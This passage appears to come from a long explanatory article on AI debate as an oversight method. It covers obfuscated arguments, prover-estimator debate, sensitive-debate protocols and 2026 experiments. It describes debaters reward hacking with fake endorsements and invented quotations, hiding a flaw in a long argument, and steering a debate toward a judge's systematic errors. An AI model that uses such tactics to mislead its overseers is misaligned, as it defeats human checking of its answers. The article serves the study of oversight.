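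In other cases, the critic finds the flaw but can't get the judge to accept it. The Google DeepMind critic may be an example, since it learned to recognise wrong answers but made slow progress at convincing the judge. However, when training it to recognise wrong answers, Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for a correct verdict, which it could reach without finding the false step. It may therefore have struggled to persuade the judge partly because it knew that an answer was wrong but not where.

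Testing the critic separately from the debate would help distinguish these cases:

| Why the flaw survives | Critic privately thinks the answer is wrong | Critic can name the false step | Judge accepts the objection once it hears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated argument | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Shared blind spot | No | No | Possibly |
| Failure to persuade | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the 2026 runs can show

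Most of the exploits researchers reported in 2026, such as a lone generator's fake endorsements and a critic's invented quotations, are easy to see in the transcripts. This is partly because researchers looked for exploits by reading transcripts, and a flaw that a capable critic can't find is unlikely to stand out to a reader. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking debate prevents. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) say in *Research update*, the MATS team's account of its experiment, that it is unclear whether fixing their critic's tricks would make debate robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

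The answer key is better evidence than the transcripts, because it can be used to find every wrong answer the judge accepts, however well hidden the error is. If Google DeepMind's generator had switched to hidden flaws on a large scale, the judge's agreement with the truth should have fallen. That agreement stayed level for much longer than it did without a critic, so any such switch was probably limited.

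But the generator had little to gain from switching. Solutions to contest problems are rarely long enough to hide one error among hundreds of steps, and the judge could solve most of the problems itself. The judge also ruled on the final answer, so it could reject a wrong one without finding the false step. The debates had no subclaims, so the generator could not benefit from leading the critic to pursue the wrong one. The MATS runs also limited message length, which left even less room for a long argument.

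In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to debate answers to questions about long passages. One model split a claim into subclaims, the other estimated how likely each was to be true, and the first chose which subclaim to pursue. Much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the last claim. Guan and Hou report that the players either exploited the estimating model's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

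They attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies the theory favours and those training produces, and they argue that the experiment's small scale does not fully explain it, though it is hard to be sure with models this small. Even without any training, the estimating model sometimes failed to give a valid probability. A false claim about a passage is also usually easier to refute than one hidden in a long chain of reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence that debate with subclaims is hard to train than that models learn to hide flaws.

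### A test for hidden flaws

To test whether exploitation moves to hidden flaws, researchers would need a task with long, fragile arguments and a complete answer key, such as predicting the output of large computer programs. The generator would state the output and split its prediction into claims about stages of the calculation. The debate would follow one branch, and a frozen judge would rule on the last claim. Running the program outside the training process would show which answers and intermediate claims were true. After practice on many similar programs, a critic might recognise a wrong output without knowing where the calculation went wrong.

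Task difficulty would need careful adjustment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that ordinary training from human feedback may be good enough on simple tasks, while training with AI assistance may never get started on very complex ones. The training run could begin with ten-step arguments and gradually lengthen them to thousands of steps. The same judge should also grade answers by themselves, with a single objection from a critic, and with subclaims.

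Researchers could then replay the debates in which a false answer won, changing one thing at a time:

1. Tell the critic where the error is. If it now wins, the problem was finding the error. If it still loses, the problem was persuading the judge.
2. Replace the critic with an equally capable one from another model family. If the new critic sees at once that the answer is wrong, the original players probably shared a blind spot.
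3. Give the original critic 10 or 100 times as much computing power. In a reply to a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant suggested that many weaker hidden flaws would come to light this way. The prime-factor example is harder because a search gives no useful result until it finds a factor.

If exploitation moved to hidden flaws, the judge would at first accept fewer false answers, as the critic learned to expose ordinary exploits, and later accept more. The winning false arguments would become longer and contain fewer false steps, and most would lose if the critic knew where the error was. If debate protected the judge, the judge would keep accepting few false answers as the arguments grew longer, and would still accept honest arguments of the same length. Tracking honest arguments is essential because a judge that rejected every long argument would also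 accept few false answers.

Training might not discover the tactic, so in some runs researchers could first train the generator to use Barnes and Christiano's recipe in 1 per cent of its answers. Whether that share then grew or shrank during debate training would show whether debate rewards the tactic or deters it. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N method could provide a first test that needs less compute, in which researchers add such arguments to a pool of ordinary answers and measure how often they win.

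Other runs should start without these examples, to see whether models find the tactic on their own. These runs would need a large sample of wrong answers, because if one in 1,000 relied on a hidden flaw, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such answer.

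## Whether a redesigned debate can make hidden flaws unprofitable

In an ordinary recursive debate, the critic must choose the branch that contains the error, so a debater who hides one error among thousands of steps usually wins. Theorists have responded by changing the rules so that the debater gains nothing from such an argument, even if neither player finds the error.

### When the critic can check every step

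An earlier redesign, doubly-efficient debate, limits the work an honest debater needs to do, whereas the PSPACE and NEXP results set no limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* considers problems that a model can solve in T steps, each of which a person could check. It proves that an honest debater can win with work on the order of T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of rulings, however large T is. As in the logic-circuit debate, one player writes out the whole calculation and the other points to a step for the judge to check.

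A second version allows for steps that people disagree about. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If its opponent disputes the prediction, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

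This version works well only if small errors in such predictions barely affect the conclusion. If changing every prediction by one percentage point can change the conclusion's probability by up to K points, the judge must make on the order of K² rulings. A conclusion about the average of many survey answers easily meets the condition, but one about whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because one wrong answer reverses the result.

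In both versions, an honest critic has to work through the whole written argument. The paper leaves open the problem of obfuscated arguments that are too long to write out.

### Asking for odds instead of the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the opponent to name the false subclaim. It only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true. They call the generator the prover and its opponent the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

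1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states the probability that it is correct. The higher this probability, the larger the prover's opening payment on average.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. These can depend on whether earlier subclaims are true, so the estimator can express the belief that exactly one is false.
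4. The new estimates imply a probability for the original claim. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim. The prover gains if the estimate was wrong in the direction it predicted and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

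The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise by a constant factor each round, so catching the estimator late in the debate outweighs any earlier losses. In the original post, the size of the reward is fixed for each round. A later version, used in the example below, makes the reward proportional to the estimator's error.

### One round in numbers

Suppose the opening reward is worth up to 1, the check in step 4 up to 10, and the judge's ruling up to 100. The prover falsely claims that the town hall repairs cost £940,000. It splits the invoices into ten batches and gives a total for each. Both players can tell that the overall figure is wrong and that one batch's total is wrong, but neither knows which batch.

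The estimator gives the claim a probability of zero, so the opening payment is zero. It then gives the first batch a 9/10 chance of being right. If the first is right, the second has an 8/9 chance, and so on until the tenth, which has no chance if the other nine are right. Each batch considered alone has a 9/10 chance of being right, but the chance that all ten are right is zero. That matches the estimator's first figure, so the prover gains nothing from the check.

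The prover now picks a batch and says 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten, the batch is right and the prover gains 100 × 0.1 = 10. One time in ten, the batch is wrong and the prover loses 100 × 0.9 = 90. Its average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Saying 90 per cent is too high also averages zero. Under the older rules, the critic would have had to guess the batch, and the prover would have won nine times in ten.

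If the claim had been true and the estimator honest, the prover would have received the opening reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. The prover therefore does better by being honest than by hiding a flaw, which earns a total of 0.

### Why nobody has to find the flaw

The estimator succeeds because the prover cannot tell the estimator's answers from the truth. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if nobody with a given amount of computing power can do more than very slightly better than chance at guessing which source a sample came from. Here, the two sources are the correct answers to the subclaims and answers drawn at random using the estimator's probabilities. A prover that could tell these apart could collect rewards by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, but the predictions of a prover that can't will earn almost nothing on average.

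A prover that doesn't know where its own flaw is cannot profit from the estimator's ignorance of it. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of rain every day doesn't know which days will be dry, but if it rains on nine days in ten, nobody equally ignorant can make money by betting against the forecast.

The proof constructs a suitable estimator by repeated correction. The estimator starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers, and each correction removes a way in which the prover's behaviour could distinguish the estimates from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, so the finished estimator is not too complex. However, each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out this procedure on a question they cannot already solve. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way. *Towards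 a Theory of Learnability via Debate* raises this concern about debate in general.

The estimator also has to know roughly what the prover knows. Suppose the prover itself planted the error in the seventh batch. It could pick any other batch, say that 90 per cent is too low, and gain 10 every time, ten times what it would gain by being honest. When a commenter asked about this, Irving replied that the theory assumes players with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. He also suggested letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context, and said that the result would not hold if the prover were a stronger or very different model. Using two copies of one model makes it harder for the prover to hide what it knows, but the copies are also more likely to share blind spots.

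### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

Let n be the length of the question in bits, and suppose that a complete argument a person could check has about nᶜ steps, for some constant c. The main theorem uses two conditions:

- **Stability.** If the estimator's error on every subclaim is less than ε, the resulting error on the main claim is less than ε/2.
- **Provability.** The prover can correctly answer the main question and every subclaim it raises.

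If both hold on nearly all questions, an honest prover can earn an average of at least (1 − ε)/n on those questions, whatever the estimator does. For any prover strategy, some estimator of limited complexity can cap the prover's average reward at about 1/n times the fraction of its answers that are correct, so lying lowers the prover's reward.

The equilibrium result assumes that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Under this assumption, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 96 per cent when ε = 0.01.

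The limit on a dishonest prover's reward does not depend on stability. If the players cannot find stable arguments that they know how to defend, the prover's average reward should fall below a known threshold. Developers could then tell, without an answer key, that training had failed. But this warning depends on how well the estimator is trained, because a badly trained one would let the prover's reward rise even without such arguments.

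The difference in reward between honesty and lying is about 1/n, so training needs about n debates to get a useful signal. Ordinary recursive debate needs about nᶜ if the critic picks branches at random. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, that is a thousand debates instead of a million.

The estimator's computing requirements are less encouraging. The theorem bounds its size by a multiple of q·2²ᵠ·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per split, d is the number of rounds, and η is the error allowed in limiting the prover's reward. Revealing a difference of 1/n requires an η smaller than 1/n, so the bound grows roughly as n³. By this measure, the protocol saves computing power only on arguments with more than about n³ steps.

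The factor q·2²ᵠ is about 5,000 for five subclaims and 10 million for ten. The theorem also sets q at a multiple of c(8/ε)ᶜ. With ε = 0.1 and c = 2, that expression is 12,800, and 2²ᵠ then has more than 7,000 digits, so nobody could build the estimator from the theorem's proof. The theorem does show how the required computation grows with the length of the question.

### True claims the protocol may fail to establish

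Brown-Cohen and Irving explain stability by treating subclaims as pieces of evidence. If the estimator believes each piece with 90 per cent probability, it should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent probability. Three independent pieces of evidence meet this standard if any two establish the claim, because the claim then has a 97 per cent chance of being true. If all three are required, the chance is only 73 per cent.

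Without stability, a dishonest estimator can deny a true claim with little penalty. Suppose the claim is certainly true but the estimator gives it a probability of 0.2, cutting the prover's opening payment from 1 to 0.2. If any two of three pieces of evidence are enough to establish the claim, the estimator has no good way to continue. If it estimated the pieces truthfully, it would reveal that its first estimate was wrong and lose 8. To stay consistent, it would have to give each piece a probability of about 0.29, and it would then lose 71 when the judge ruled.

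If the claim depends on all 1,000 steps, the estimator can give each step a probability of 0.9984. Together, these probabilities imply a probability of about 0.2 for the whole claim, and the estimator loses only 0.16 when the judge rules on any one step.

| What the true claim needs | Estimator | Opening payment | Check after the split | Judge's ruling | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
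| Either kind of support | Honest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of three pieces of evidence | Lies, then tells the truth | 0.2 | 8 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Any two of three pieces of evidence | Lies throughout | 0.2 | 0 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| All of 1,000 steps | Lies throughout | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The estimator's goal is to keep the prover's total low, so it does better by being honest in the evidence case and by lying in the 1,000-step case. Raising the final stakes tenfold would deter this lie, but the opening payoff, which rewards a correct answer, would then be tiny compared with the gains and losses of later rounds.

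Barnes pointed out in a comment on the post that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The honest proof about the primality test in the RSA-2048 example is such an argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a fragile argument has a stable version whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each claim the judge might have to decide. The stable version relies on a majority vote among those pieces. But someone has to know that the pieces are independent, because ten studies that use the same faulty survey provide little more evidence than one.

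Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by debating questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the book's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence of that.

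The provability condition excludes some true claims, such as those a model has learned only through experience and cannot defend step by step. Irving noted that, without this condition, one could restate a problem in an algebraic form that always supplies plenty of independent evidence. But the restatement would not help a prover that could not work out the answers to the new claims.

### Was safety ever in doubt?

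Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for oversight methods that split up questions. The disagreement is about two properties of a debate protocol, soundness and completeness. A protocol is sound if false claims never or only rarely win, and complete if an honest player can win with a true claim. It needs both, because a judge that rejects every claim would make it sound but useless.

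Pfau asked whether Barnes had already seen obfuscation as purely a completeness problem. Even if she had, he thought the result should change the minds of most other people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the examples she had given in 2020.

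Soundness still matters if the concern is that training will reward hidden flaws. The protocol removes that reward, but an honest prover can still win with a long argument if the argument survives a few errors. Barnes's objection applies to what the generator learns. If true answers that need fragile arguments earn as little reward as false ones, training will not reinforce them.

Both properties also require the judge to be right about the last claim. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagined judges who always find cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so it can steer the debate to a claim the judge gets wrong. An estimator that gives the true probability then loses when the judge rules, and one that predicts the judge's mistakes may have to give inconsistent estimates. Irving agreed that systematic human errors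 can break the method and called this a big issue. The redesign can therefore keep a prover from gaining by hiding flaws, but the prover can still exploit a fixed judge's own errors.

### Random checks and a limit on any redesign

In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, in which the critic doesn't estimate any probabilities. After each split, the critic either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the prover loses immediately, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

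They give the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a topic are correct and support it. The prover says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the prover must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it cites. A random check of one cited paper therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false subclaim. But if the prover cites 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper is enough to make the claim false, and a random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

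The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. It is the smallest total weight the subclaims can have when each weight is zero or more and every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. When the conclusion is false, a critic that picks subclaims in proportion to these weights has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. In the example, ρ is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim and 50 when 50 of 99 do. For a conclusion that needs all of n subclaims, ρ is n.

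The critic needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but it doesn't need to know which of them are false. Over d rounds, it catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times would give a 99 per cent chance of catching the error, whereas checking every final claim would take 970,299 rulings if each claim split into 99 subclaims. Deterrence would take fewer repetitions. Sixteen debates per answer would reach the 21 per cent exposure rate from the earlier example.

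This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee applies to each question instead of to an average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they offer no training experiment to support that.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for rulings. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ rulings. For an argument split into 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, being right 90 per cent of the time takes at least 800 rulings. Changing the rules of debate therefore cannot make one hidden error in a fragile argument detectable with only a few rulings. Some proof systems in computer science avoid such limits by using the code of the checking procedure. Nobody has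 the code for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could be adapted.

The protocol rejects fragile arguments, including honest ones. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. This is reasonable for a scientific literature review, but less so for a mathematical proof, where each step is exact and the conclusion depends on all of them.

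### An implementation with small language models

Guan and Hou describe their June 2026 study, published in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium, as the first complete implementation of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. The models debated questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, and in each round the models held three debates on every question in a batch. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round and the prover after every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover, as the theory recommends.

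However, Guan and Hou changed the estimator's incentives. In the theory, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. They instead trained it to match the verdicts of the stronger models that served as judges, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

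The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. Their Brier scores also fluctuated, and their prover rewards were close to zero. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50 per cent even though it could read the passage.

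This experiment barely tested the protocol under optimisation pressure, because the prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, meaning that training hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Their summary that the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses is therefore hard to accept. They planned to compare the protocol with direct answers and with ordinary recursive debate, but they report only training measurements, which do not show whether it produced more correct answers than either.

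The study also did not test hidden flaws. Its debates were shallow, and the researchers neither built a set of obfuscated arguments nor measured how often they appeared. They recommend first making the judges' verdicts reliable, then training the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the two players together. Once that training is stable, they would test the protocol on deep debates with deliberately hidden flaws.
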